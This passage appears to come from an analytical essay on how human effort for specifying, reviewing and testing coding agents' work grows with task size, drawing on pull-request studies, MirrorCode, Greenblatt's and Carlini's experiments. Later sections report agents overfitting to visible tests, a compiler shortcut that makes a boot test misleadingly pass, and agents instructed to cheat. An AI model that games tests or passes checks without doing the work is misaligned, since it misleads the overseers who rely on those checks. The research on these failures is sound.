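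Some programmers doubt that specifying can ever be much less work than coding. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a description precise enough to reliably produce a working program must become code or something close to it. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for coordinating coding agents. OpenAI published it with a specification and invited readers to have an agent build their own version. The specification is a sixth as long as the program, and it lists database fields, gives formulas for retry delays and includes pseudocode. Yet when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs and made no progress on a trivial test task.

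That failure doesn't prove that the specification was incomplete. In the Upwork tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the time even with complete requirements. Gonzalez also points out that most programs for reading YAML, a common data format, deviate from its specification, even though the specification is very detailed and comes with its own test suite. Both are failures to follow a specification, and a longer one may not help.

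A specification can be shorter than the code because it only has to describe what the person would accept, and many different programs could meet that description. Symphony's list of database fields belongs in the specification only if its users would reject a different list. An agent with general knowledge of how such programs usually work can fill in the rest. But general knowledge doesn't include facts about a particular client, which is why the success rate in the Upwork tasks rose so much once the agent could ask questions.

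The measured length of specifications relative to the code varies widely. CodeSpeak's *Real-World Case Studies* reports specifications of 14, 38 and 21 lines for pieces of open-source code with 139, 255 and 165 lines. The company's tool then regenerated code that passed the projects' tests. Each piece belonged to an existing project, so part of its specification was already in the surrounding code and tests. Formal specifications can be far longer. University of Oslo's *Estimating the Human Effort for Software Specification*, a proposal for a student thesis, mentions some that are three times the length of the code.

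None of these ratios gives the scaling exponent, which is below 1 only if the ratio shrinks as programs grow. Testing whether it shrinks would require specifications for small and large programs of the same kind, each just detailed enough to satisfy the program's users, and no study seems to have collected them. The result should depend on where the details missing from the specifications come from.

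### When a program already exists

The instruction "Rewrite this program in another language so that it behaves the same" is the same length whether the program has a thousand lines or a million, because the old program contains the details and the agent can look them up by running it. ProgramBench, a benchmark described in *SpecFirst* (2026), gives the agent a working program without its source code and leaves it to discover what the program does. MirrorCode, which *SWE-Journey* (2026) mentions among benchmarks for long tasks, also requires agents to rebuild whole programs from their behaviour.

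Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, summarize a report by Abenhaim on restructuring code without changing what it does, in a codebase of 717,725 lines. The agent wrote the specification itself, refined it against the code in 14 cycles, implemented it, and then checked the result in 17 more cycles. The process fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program, and nobody reviewed the generated code. However, the job may have touched only part of the codebase, and the number of cycles can't be converted into human hours.

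In such cases, the time people spend on specification should hardly grow with size, giving an exponent near 0. But it does grow with the number of intended differences from the old program. If the owner wants to fix some of the old program's oddities and keep others that customers rely on, someone has to decide about each one, and a larger program probably has more of them. A test suite can replace the old program as the specification, but it doesn't specify behaviour it doesn't test. If the suite doesn't exist yet, writing it is part of the specification work.

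### When people write the specification first

A new product has no older version to consult. In spec-driven development, people write down what the software should do before an agent writes the code, and *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* describes this document as the source of truth for both the people and the agent. The practice has spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public code repositories, almost all of them started in 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 popular, active repositories more closely.

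The interviewees rarely wrote specifications from scratch. They told the agent what they wanted, then read and corrected its draft. Human effort therefore depends heavily on how much there is to read. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), which reports building a coding agent from a 926-word specification, recommends staying under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. Across the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the median was 19 specifications of 673 words each. At the same rate of 100 words a minute, one of these takes about seven minutes to read and all 19 take about two hours, not counting time spent thinking or correcting.

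Since the two most widely used tools start a new specification for every change, reading time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of changes. It could grow faster if each change affects more existing features as the system expands. One interviewee said that a small change might be related to ten other features, and Agarwal and colleagues report that specifications for existing systems can become larger than the code. Standing instructions reduce the reading because a team writes down its conventions once and can leave them out of later specifications.

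How people use the method could also make effort appear to grow more slowly than it does. Most practitioners skipped specifications for small jobs because the overhead wasn't worth it. Most of those who used other people's tools read specifications only in part or had another agent review them. Partial reading saves time on long documents but leaves more decisions to the agent. In a sample of 1,000 specifications judged by a language model, an estimated 78% contained implementation details, such as class names or library versions, that a person might not need to settle. Some practitioners added such details because they didn't trust the agent with a difficult part, so better agents should make some of these details unnecessary.

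It's unclear whether the extra planning is worthwhile. One team compared the method with direct prompting and wrote on Reddit that it took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). The team also said it couldn't prove that the method improved the code. Most interviewees found agents more reliable with a specification, but they couldn't tell how much of this was due to improvements in the models over the same period.

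### When preferences appear with the result

People often can't say what they want from software until they see a version that isn't right. A shop owner who asks for a sales dashboard may realize that weekly figures are more useful than daily ones only after seeing the daily ones. The owner can't include such a preference in the first specification, however carefully they write it. Some practitioners in the interviews built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea, and others kept changing their specifications as the software developed. For this reason, Breunig (2026), in *Learnings from a No-Code Library*, describes spec-driven development as a feedback loop rather than a straight line from specification to code.

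In the Upwork conversations where clients added requirements after their initial request, an average of 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, when many clients had probably seen some of the work. Li and colleagues excluded design-heavy jobs, where latent preferences should matter most, because they are hard to test objectively. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) builds such preferences into its tasks by having a simulated user start with an incomplete request and reveal more after looking at the agent's plan and work.

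Human time then depends on how many results a person has to look at and how many times. Suppose a product has 12 screens and each look takes five minutes. The first three screens need three looks each, after which the agent has learned the owner's taste and the other nine need only one. That makes 18 looks, or an hour and a half. With 120 screens, it makes 126 looks, or ten and a half hours. The task is ten times as large and takes seven times as long to review, which gives an apparent exponent of 0.85, but each additional screen still adds five minutes. The owner can lower the exponent further only by accepting some screens without looking at them.

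A more capable agent can produce a rough version in minutes, so people can find out what they want before much work depends on it. They then have less to redo when they change their minds, even if they do so just as often.

### Who divides a large task

Someone also has to divide a large job into parts. Doing this well requires knowing which parts depend on each other, which can be tested separately, and where the agent is likely to go wrong. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) spent time planning and splitting tasks up front so they would have less to review and repair later. They also said they don't always know in advance how much guidance an agent needs, so they can't easily tell when they are planning too much.

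Agents can now divide the work themselves. In *AECP* (2026), a lead agent reads a complete specification and splits the program into modules, each with a file path, a one-line purpose and a list of the modules it depends on. In one example it produced 26 modules. Other agents then write the modules and pass findings to the agents whose work depends on theirs. The planning agent in *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (2026) also decides which kinds of agents the job needs. Both systems start from a finished requirements document, so people still have to specify the work.

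People usually still check the plan. *Agentsway* (2025), a proposed method for teams of agents, has a person verify and approve the plan before work begins. In *SPOQ* (2026), people validate what the agents do, and agents can ask for help when a task is ambiguous. A plan takes longer to check when its parts are more closely connected. With 26 modules, there are 325 possible pairs, and doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If each module depends on at most three others, there are at most 78 connections to check, and doubling the number of modules only doubles that limit. A good division therefore takes less time to check, but recognizing one requires some of the same knowledge as making one.

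Abdo and Brom provide the most detailed record of such a process. It covers nine pieces of work, which they call features, in seven of their own projects. Five of the nine produced books or research documents instead of software. An agent interviews the user, then writes a record of decisions, a specification, a plan and a task list. The user approves each document before the agent starts the next, and a main agent then assigns the tasks to other agents. The features had 581 planned tasks in total, or about 65 each, so the user approved four documents per feature instead of assigning every task. Larger features still need only four approvals, though the documents are longer.

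Before the user saw the documents, a separate reviewing agent checked them against a list of typical defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review found a problem serious enough to require a fix in 15 of 20 documents. Some of these may have been false alarms, since the reviewer is a language model too. But if most were real, first drafts of plans usually contain mistakes, and an automatic reviewer can save people some of the work of finding them. It can't tell whether a plan free of such defects will lead to the product the user had in mind. Delegation among agents removes much of the effort of writing and assigning tasks, but people still have to judge the plan before approving it. Anyone who only skims it will encounter the remaining mistakes in the code, where there is far more to read.

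## Reading and reviewing changes of different sizes

A reviewer who opens a pull request works out what the change is for, reads it, follows its effects into the rest of the program and decides whether to accept it. Finding the purpose usually means reading a description and perhaps a bug report, which takes about as long for 500 lines as for 50 if both changes do a single thing. Reading the code takes longer the more lines there are. Following its effects takes longer the more other parts depend on it. A new rounding rule for tax may need only one line, but if forty functions use the result, the reviewer has forty places to consider. Four hundred lines of new help text take longer to read and affect nothing else. The decision itself is mostly a fixed cost. Roughly:

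review time = fixed time + (time per line × lines) + (time per connection × connections)

The fixed part again makes effort seem to grow more slowly than size when all the changes are small. But review time can grow faster than the number of lines if large changes are more entangled with the rest of the program.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked programmers' eyes while they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. The label added about five seconds to the review of a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds on average. It made no meaningful difference for very short code, and the extra time grew with the code's complexity. Most participants said they read from top to bottom and followed calls to other functions as they reached them.

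Reviewers also draw on code that the change doesn't touch. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 public repositories. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named existing code outside the change, such as a function that the agent should have used. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times higher for every tenfold increase in the repository's code files, which corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.13. Most of the rise came between small and mid-sized repositories, and people's own pull requests showed a similar pattern. The automatic method for detecting these references missed many of them, and after a correction for its errors the data no longer ruled out a flat trend. The study also didn't measure the time reviewers spent searching the codebase, which may be long even for a one-line comment.

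Some teams now judge a change by how much it could affect if it were faulty, rather than by its length. InfoQ (2026) describes this practice at the software company Rootly, where engineers look at a change's "blast radius".

### Reading speeds before coding agents

The best-known measurements of reading speed predate coding agents. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk's 2009 study used exercises from a training programme in which programmers reviewed their own work. Those who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in the code. Jason Cohen's 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line when a change was longer than a few hundred lines or when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. Large changes may contain more routine code, so the drop doesn't prove that reviewers missed more.

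Farrag's survey of earlier work includes two findings from the 2010s on the size of changes. At Microsoft, the share of useful review comments fell as changes touched more files. In one open-source project, tasks that altered more code and more files led to more corrections during review.

Nobody has established a comparable safe speed for reviewing code written by agents, but the older figure of 200 lines an hour gives a sense of scale. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request at the companies DX tracks grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. At 200 lines an hour, reading one would take 22 minutes instead of 13. The passage in the eye-tracking study took 2.5 seconds a line to read, and at that pace 200 lines would take about eight minutes. One passage is thin evidence, but it suggests that careful reviewers spend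 most of that hour rereading and following connections.

### What pull-request records measure

Most of the 2026 studies use public records from GitHub, a website where developers store code and review changes. These records contain waiting times, comments and outcomes, but not how long reviewers spent reviewing.

Waiting time includes nights, weekends and queues. If a change sits untouched from Friday to Monday and then gets a ten-minute review, its recorded waiting time is three days. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that the median time to a decision was under an hour for changes by OpenAI's Codex, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. The mean for Codex was 19.4 hours, because a minority of changes waited much longer. For a single reviewer, waiting time is at best an upper limit on the time spent on a change after it was submitted.

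Comments are a closer measure of attention, but a reviewer can read for an hour and approve the change without commenting. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that people wrote 28% of the review comments on agents' pull requests and AI agents wrote the rest. More than a quarter of the human comments were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a failed check. Developers also change the code directly, which accounted for 17% of their interventions in agents' pull requests, according to an abstract in the programme of MSR 2026, a conference on mining software repositories.

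A merge rate mainly measures whether someone with the authority to accept a change wanted it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the same person submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human-written ones. Ingale and Csallner found that agents' pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to settle than those without, but were merged at similar rates.

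Many of these studies analyse the same dataset, AIDev, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. They often use the same 33,596 pull requests from five agents in fairly popular projects. These pull requests date from 2025 or earlier, when agents were much weaker. Codex wrote 65% of them, and a single agent can determine the overall result. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), which covers 71,677 pull requests, excluding Codex changed a gap linked to co-authorship from −21.8 to +23.7 percentage points.

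### How comments, merging and conflicts vary with size

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict review effort from what is known when an agent submits a change. They defined effort as the number of reviews and comments, including those from bots, and tried to identify the top fifth of 33,707 pull requests by effort. Effort correlated with size at about 0.6. A model trained on earlier pull requests and tested on later ones ranked a high-effort pull request above a lower-effort one 93% of the time using only the number of changed lines, and 96% of the time when it also used file types and other features.

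In repositories that the model had not seen, the figures fell to 65% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the apparent effect of size therefore depended on which projects and agents the changes came from. The correlation doesn't give the scaling exponent either. Larger changes tend to attract more comments, but ten times the lines could attract twice as many or twenty times as many. The range of sizes is also narrow. Three quarters of the pull requests in the team's breakdown by size changed fewer than about 324 lines, which would take less than two hours to read at the old inspection speed. These data are therefore little help in estimating effort on tasks that would take a person weeks.

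Identifying the most discussed fifth of pull requests is also easier than predicting the amount of discussion. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), review effort was harder to predict than acceptance because it depends on more than the patch. A better forecast would need information such as how busy the reviewers are and whether they have worked with the author before. Agents' changes tended to get more discussion than people's and had somewhat longer review cycles.

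Larger changes are less likely to merge. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests merged and that the rest were larger and touched more files. Nachuma and Zibran found lower merge odds for larger changes even after accounting for the agent and whether anyone had reviewed the change. Farrag also cites a 2026 "dose-response" analysis by Destefanis and colleagues, in which the dose is the size of the change. The analysis related size to the chance of merging and to friction in review, and found a negative relation for every agent.

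But size explains little of the difference between merged and unmerged changes. In Yoshioka and colleagues' model, features describing a change's size and commits (saved steps of work) accounted for about 4% of the explanatory power, and attributes of the submitter accounted for 76%. A lower merge rate also doesn't mean that reviewers spent more time, because a reviewer can reject 5,000 lines after glancing at the description. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, merged and unmerged changes differed very little in their number of review comments, even though the unmerged ones were larger.

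Merge conflicts add work beyond reading the changes. They occur when two changes alter the same lines and Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, can't combine them, so a person or an agent has to decide what to keep. *AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 unmerged agent pull requests.

| Typical number of lines added or deleted | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|
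| 2 | 9.9% |
| 25 | almost 30% |
| 46 to 185 | 32% to 33% |
| More than 185 | slightly lower |

The share triples between 2 and 25 lines and then barely changes. Resolving conflicts could still take more effort as changes grow, since a large change can conflict in more places. Conflicting pull requests had a median of two affected files but an average of 540 lines inside conflicts, so a few very large ones account for much of the total. The simulation excludes merged pull requests, whose conflicts somebody had already resolved. Some conflicts may result from delay, because the surrounding code can change more the longer a pull request stays open.

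### Reviews that leave no record

Duma and colleagues found no recorded human review for 84% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. 61.4% had no recorded review at all, and only AI agents had reviewed another 22.7%. In projects that had both agent and human pull requests, 69.9% of agents' changes and 69.2% of people's changes had no recorded human review. Merging without a recorded review seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code.

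A pull request with no recorded review may still have been read by someone. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a dataset from mid-2025 in which a single developer read, fixed and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of cases. Someone working alone has little reason to write comments. The measured share of reviewed pull requests also depends on which ones researchers include. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests and kept 9,799 as reviewed by people. In newer data from Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer.

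Some changes merged too quickly for anyone to have read them after submission. In the data of Dao and colleagues, 28.3% merged within a minute, and the median one changed 68 lines, which would take about 20 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. Nearly all of these fast merges involved Codex. The developers either read the code before opening the pull request or accepted it without careful reading. The records don't show which, so the effort of reviewing the median change could have been about 20 minutes or almost zero.

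Duma and colleagues didn't account for the size of the changes, so their data can't show whether people are more likely to review large ones.

### Why large changes can seem cheap to review

Reviewers may skim changes that are too large to read in the time they have. *Does PR size actually matter?*, a blog post by Sourcery, which sells review software, reports that very large changes merge faster and suggests that people read them in less detail. At 200 lines an hour, a 10,000-line change would take 50 hours to review, and few reviewers spend that long on one change.

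Suppose code has one defect per 100 lines and a careful reader finds half the defects in the code they read. The reader reads 200 lines an hour but spends at most 45 minutes on a change.

| Lines changed | Time for careful reading | Time spent with the limit | Defects missed by careful reading | Defects missed with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 1 h | 45 min | 1 | 1.25 |
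| 800 | 4 h | 45 min | 4 | 7.25 |
| 3,200 | 16 h | 45 min | 16 | 31.25 |

The time spent on review does not increase with the size of the change between 200 and 3,200 lines, so its scaling exponent over that range is zero. But the effort needed for a given quality is still proportional to size, so larger changes are left with more defects. An exponent for human effort is therefore meaningful only if the result is equally reliable at every size.

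Reviewers in real projects may be giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the amount of code submitted by regular contributors to 2,135 public repositories used in AI research and development rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per 1,000 changed lines fell, both for changes with traces of AI use and for those without. The rate could fall without anyone spending less time reviewing, since it would have dropped by about 65% if reviewers had written the same number of comments while the code grew by 183%. The analysis also counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, which lowers the rate for very large changes even if reviewers comment in proportion to size.

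The available comparison of merged code doesn't show agents introducing more bugs than people, even though less attention should let more defects through. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. However, developers gave agents mostly repetitive, well-structured tasks, and the comparison doesn't show how the number of defects grows with the size of a change.

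Selection can make large changes look easy to review even when reviewers are careful, because developers may submit simple changes whole and split up complex ones. For example, a 5,000-line change that renames a function everywhere might arrive as one pull request and take ten minutes to review, while a new 5,000-line payment system might be split into 25 pull requests of 200 lines that each take an hour. Review time would then seem to fall with size, because the data wouldn't show the 25 hours spent on the payment system as time spent on one task. Measuring how review effort grows with task size would require adding up the review time for all the pull requests that belong to each task, including the rejected ones.

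### Checking a sample

Reviewers can also save time deliberately, by checking a random sample, such as the 300 file conversions in the earlier example. If 1% of all the conversions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If a reviewer checks about 300 randomly chosen files and finds no defects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the files are wrong, however many files there are. For other limits, the required sample is about 3 divided by the share of defective files the reviewer will accept.

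However, a 1% error rate means 30 wrong files in a change of 3,000 and 3,000 in a change of 300,000. Whether sampling makes the exponent smaller depends on how many wrong files the owner will accept.

| What the owner accepts | Sample for 3,000 files | Sample for 300,000 files | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% wrong | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Up to 30 wrong for 3,000 files, growing with the square root of the total | 300 | 3,000 | 0.5 |
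| Up to 30 wrong, whatever the total | 300 | about 30,000 | 1 |

Someone converting old photographs may accept a fixed percentage of failures. A bank converting account records may care about the number of wrong accounts, in which case the sample has to grow in proportion to the total number of accounts. The middle row is an example of the square-root growth that Liang's model rules out.

A sample of 300 is enough only if the reviewer recognizes every mistake in it. If they notice only half, they need a clean sample of about 600 to support the same claim. Good work can also fail the test. If 0.5% of the files are wrong, which is within the 1% limit, a sample of 300 contains at least one mistake 78% of the time, and the reviewer then has to look further.

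A random sample will usually miss rare, severe mistakes. If one file among 3,000 would expose customers' data, a sample of 300 has a 10% chance of including it. Among 300,000 files, the chance is 0.1%. Mistakes can also cluster in an unusual kind of file. If the agent mishandles an old format that makes up 0.3% of the files, a random sample of 300 has a 41% chance of including no files in that format. Sampling each format separately solves this problem, and the effort then grows with the number of formats instead of the number of files.

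Most software is harder to check by sampling than a set of converted files, where each conversion is right or wrong on its own. In a payment system, whether a line is correct may depend on lines elsewhere, so someone who reads 300 random lines learns little about whether the system will charge customers the right amount.

Reviewers can instead focus on the parts that seem riskiest. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, an AI tool that selects the few regions of a large change that most need human attention. If it always selects the same number of regions, reviewers' reading time hardly grows with the size of the change. But the 95% calculation holds only for random samples, so reviewers have to trust that the tool hasn't left out anything important.

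InfoQ reports that Rootly does part of its checking after the merge. Developers add each significant feature switched off, then turn it on for their own team, a handful of customers, 10% of customers and finally everyone. Real use can reveal problems that reviewers would miss when reading the code, and problems that appear early affect only a few people. A fault that affects one customer in ten thousand will probably stay hidden until nearly everyone has the feature.

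## Replacing human reading with automatic checks

A computer can run thousands of tests unattended, however many lines a change has. If the tests cover enough of what matters, nobody has to read the code, and the human effort needed to check it no longer has to grow with its length.

An agent can also run the tests while it works, using the error messages to correct its code and repeating the process until everything passes or the budget runs out. This removes much of the human correction effort too, because the agent gets error messages about mistakes that a person would otherwise have to find and describe. A task twice as long may take twice as many rounds, but these don't count towards human effort.

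People still have to say what they want and provide tests they trust. This takes little time compared with the task if an existing program can supply the right answers, somebody else has already written a test suite, or the agent can write good tests itself. If people have to write new tests for every feature, their effort is still proportional to the size of the task.

Retrying also makes flaws in the tests more important. Suppose that 20% of an agent's attempts at a task are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass the tests. If the agent keeps trying until an attempt passes, about 9% of the results it delivers will be wrong. On a harder task, where only 1% of attempts are correct and 2% are still wrong but pass, two thirds of the delivered results will be wrong. People may therefore have to improve the tests as they give agents harder work.

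Agents need more than error messages to complete some long tasks. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 20 long programming tasks, and every agent, including those using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, passed fewer than 20% of them. Most failures came early in the tasks. Letting agents correct themselves from error messages helped, but less than giving them a human plan or letting a person interact with them.

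### Months of work from two hours of guidance

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes testing in early 2026 how much agents could do when their work was easy to check. He gave agents two unnamed software projects that would take people 3 to 30 person-years. He spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on. A program he had written earlier then coordinated the agents and kept them working.

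Greenblatt judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. At 167 working hours a month, that is about 500 to 2,000 hours, so the effort ratio is roughly 0.05% to 0.4% (1/2,004 to 2/501). The hypothetical teams that spend a tenth of the task's size on supervision have a ratio of 10%, which is at least 25 times higher.

The one to two hours don't include reminding the agents which metrics had priority, pushing them to continue when they treated the work as finished, and telling them to clean up their code, although the instructions already said so. But he reused much of the guidance for other tasks, which reduces the effort per task. He also expects that 15 minutes of advice every day or so would be well worth a person's time. The table adds two weeks of such advice as an illustration.

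| Human time | Ratio for 3 months of work | Ratio for 12 months of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour of guidance | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 2 hours of guidance | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| 2 hours, plus 15 minutes a day for 14 days | 1.10% | 0.27% |

The ratio stays very low, but the daily advice makes human effort grow with the time the agents run. If a project ten times as large keeps the agents busy ten times as long, it needs ten times as much advice. Human effort would then grow almost in proportion to project size again, though with a tiny coefficient.

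The amount of work is much less certain than the hours of guidance, because it is Greenblatt's own estimate and outsiders can't check it without knowing what the projects were. The agents didn't finish either project to the standard of the best existing software. One result matched or beat a large closed-source program in some respects but had bugs and lacked features. The other seemed likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. Code quality was low, though Greenblatt later developed methods that he thinks would have made it mostly acceptable. The ratio includes no time for reading the code or making it good enough for a team to maintain.

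The agents succeeded because mistakes weren't critical. They could build tests and benchmarks, spend a long time improving the software against them, and recover from bad decisions. Greenblatt estimates that on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. His estimate for the 90% horizon is much shorter, at hours or days. Someone who needs a dependable result therefore can't start a project of several months and accept the result without checking it.

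His other experiments lacked those conditions. On an AI research task where agents had to improve something already well optimized, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at choosing ideas. On safety research, they completed parts that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, and the main obstacle was poor judgement. Greenblatt thinks a check helps much more if the agent itself can use it while working than if only the people who train or evaluate the agent can.

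### A compiler with 100,000 lines

Carlini's project at Anthropic is easier to examine, because the code is public. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 took two weeks to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions that a processor can run. The work took almost 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines, could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites that Carlini used.

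Carlini doesn't give his own hours, so the project's effort ratio is unknown, but he says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He looked for good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler, watched for mistakes and designed new tests for them. When new features began to break old ones, he added a system that checked every change before it could be added to the code. He also shortened the test output because long logs distracted the agents.

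At first, hundreds of tests were failing independently, so each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, picked at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault was in the files compiled with the new compiler, so different agents could look for different bugs.

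The agents thus needed a person when the project stopped being a collection of small, separately testable tasks. This supports the view that a large system with interdependent parts is harder to supervise than a thousand similar conversions. But Carlini solved the problem with one new way of testing, which he didn't have to repeat for every file in the kernel.

Reading the compiler's code carefully at 200 lines an hour would have taken 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. Outsiders later found errors that the compiler's own tests had missed. They used Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from John Regehr's research group that generate random C programs for testing compilers. Regehr (2026) cites an early report that the new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

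Regehr then tested the compiler with YARPGen, used another tool to shrink each failing program to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the cause. He gave Codex only these examples and two established compilers for comparison, though he did discard one attempt that started from an invalid example. After 11 fixes, which Regehr never tried to understand, about 200,000 random programs from each generator produced no further errors. Under the sampling rule used earlier for converted files, each run supports 95% confidence that the compiler mistranslates fewer than one in about 67,000 programs of that kind.

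That confidence covers only the kinds of programs the tools generate. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler accepted many programs it should have rejected, such as ones that define the same name twice in the same place. Random valid programs can't reveal this fault. A free collection of tests for such errors exists, so the next round of checking could again take little human effort, but somebody first had to notice that the earlier checks missed these errors.

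Lattner, who built Clang, one of the most widely used C compilers, read the code and concluded in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that several design choices were aimed at passing tests and probably wouldn't work well beyond them. Regehr's results are more favourable, since a compiler built too narrowly around its tests would have needed more than 11 fixes. However, a compiler can need few fixes for wrong translations and still be hard to extend, and by the end of Carlini's project new features and fixes frequently broke existing functions.

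The project also benefited from decades of earlier human work. C has a written standard, large test suites and GCC, which can be used to check how almost any C program should behave. Lattner saw nothing novel in the new compiler. A team building an equally large product without these resources would have to create its own tests, and Carlini's experience suggests that creating them would be most of the job.

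### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

When Greenblatt wrote about his experiments, he expected results from METR and Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, to show that agents are especially good at replacing existing software. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped develop, has since provided those results. Agents have to rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code, but they can run the original program, read its documentation and use example tests. A solution counts only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, including hidden ones.

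One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251 and passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Nobody helped it during the run, so the only human effort was in preparing the task. According to Epoch AI, each program has hundreds to thousands of test cases, which come from the original program's tests, real data and cases written with AI help. A company replacing an old program could produce most of its tests by running the old program on inputs the company already has.

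The results by program size make it doubtful that human effort stays flat as programs grow. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when the benchmark came out in June 2026, every tested model could reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid, but none could completely rebuild any of the largest. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall success rate, 56%. The 19-day run in the headline cost $2,600 and involved one of the largest programs, so it shows how long an agent can work alone but isn't evidence that an agent can finish a program of that size.

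Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Someone who needs a complete replacement would have to fix the remaining failures or get them fixed some other way. Human effort could therefore stay almost constant up to the largest program an agent can finish and then rise sharply. A better agent would raise that limit. A fit to small programs alone would give an exponent near 0, and a fit to programs on both sides of the limit could give one well above 1.

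The models may have seen the original programs during training, because the programs are all open source. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they apparently had memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the successes, though it may have helped.

### When passing the tests isn't enough

An agent trying to pass tests may write code that does little beyond passing them. In the extreme case, it could store the expected answer to every test in a table. MirrorCode guards against this by hiding about a third of the tests and by removing the original program before scoring. When the researchers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

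Carlini's compiler contains a milder shortcut. On one common type of processor, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode. The code for this mode must fit in 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's output was almost twice that, so the compiler calls GCC for this step instead. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would pass, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly believe that the new compiler had compiled all of the code.

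*SpecBench* (2026), from the company Weco AI, measures how far agents overfit to the tests they can see by comparing their scores on visible and hidden tests. The visible tests cover each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine them. For a database, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping data, while the hidden tests contain queries that do all three. Covering such combinations can make test suites grow faster than the software, because the number of possible pairs of features, like pairs of modules, grows faster than the number of features. Test generators like Regehr's avoid this problem because people write the generator once.

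Even good tests leave out much of what makes a change acceptable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified, almost all of which had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had once merged, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such judgements vary.

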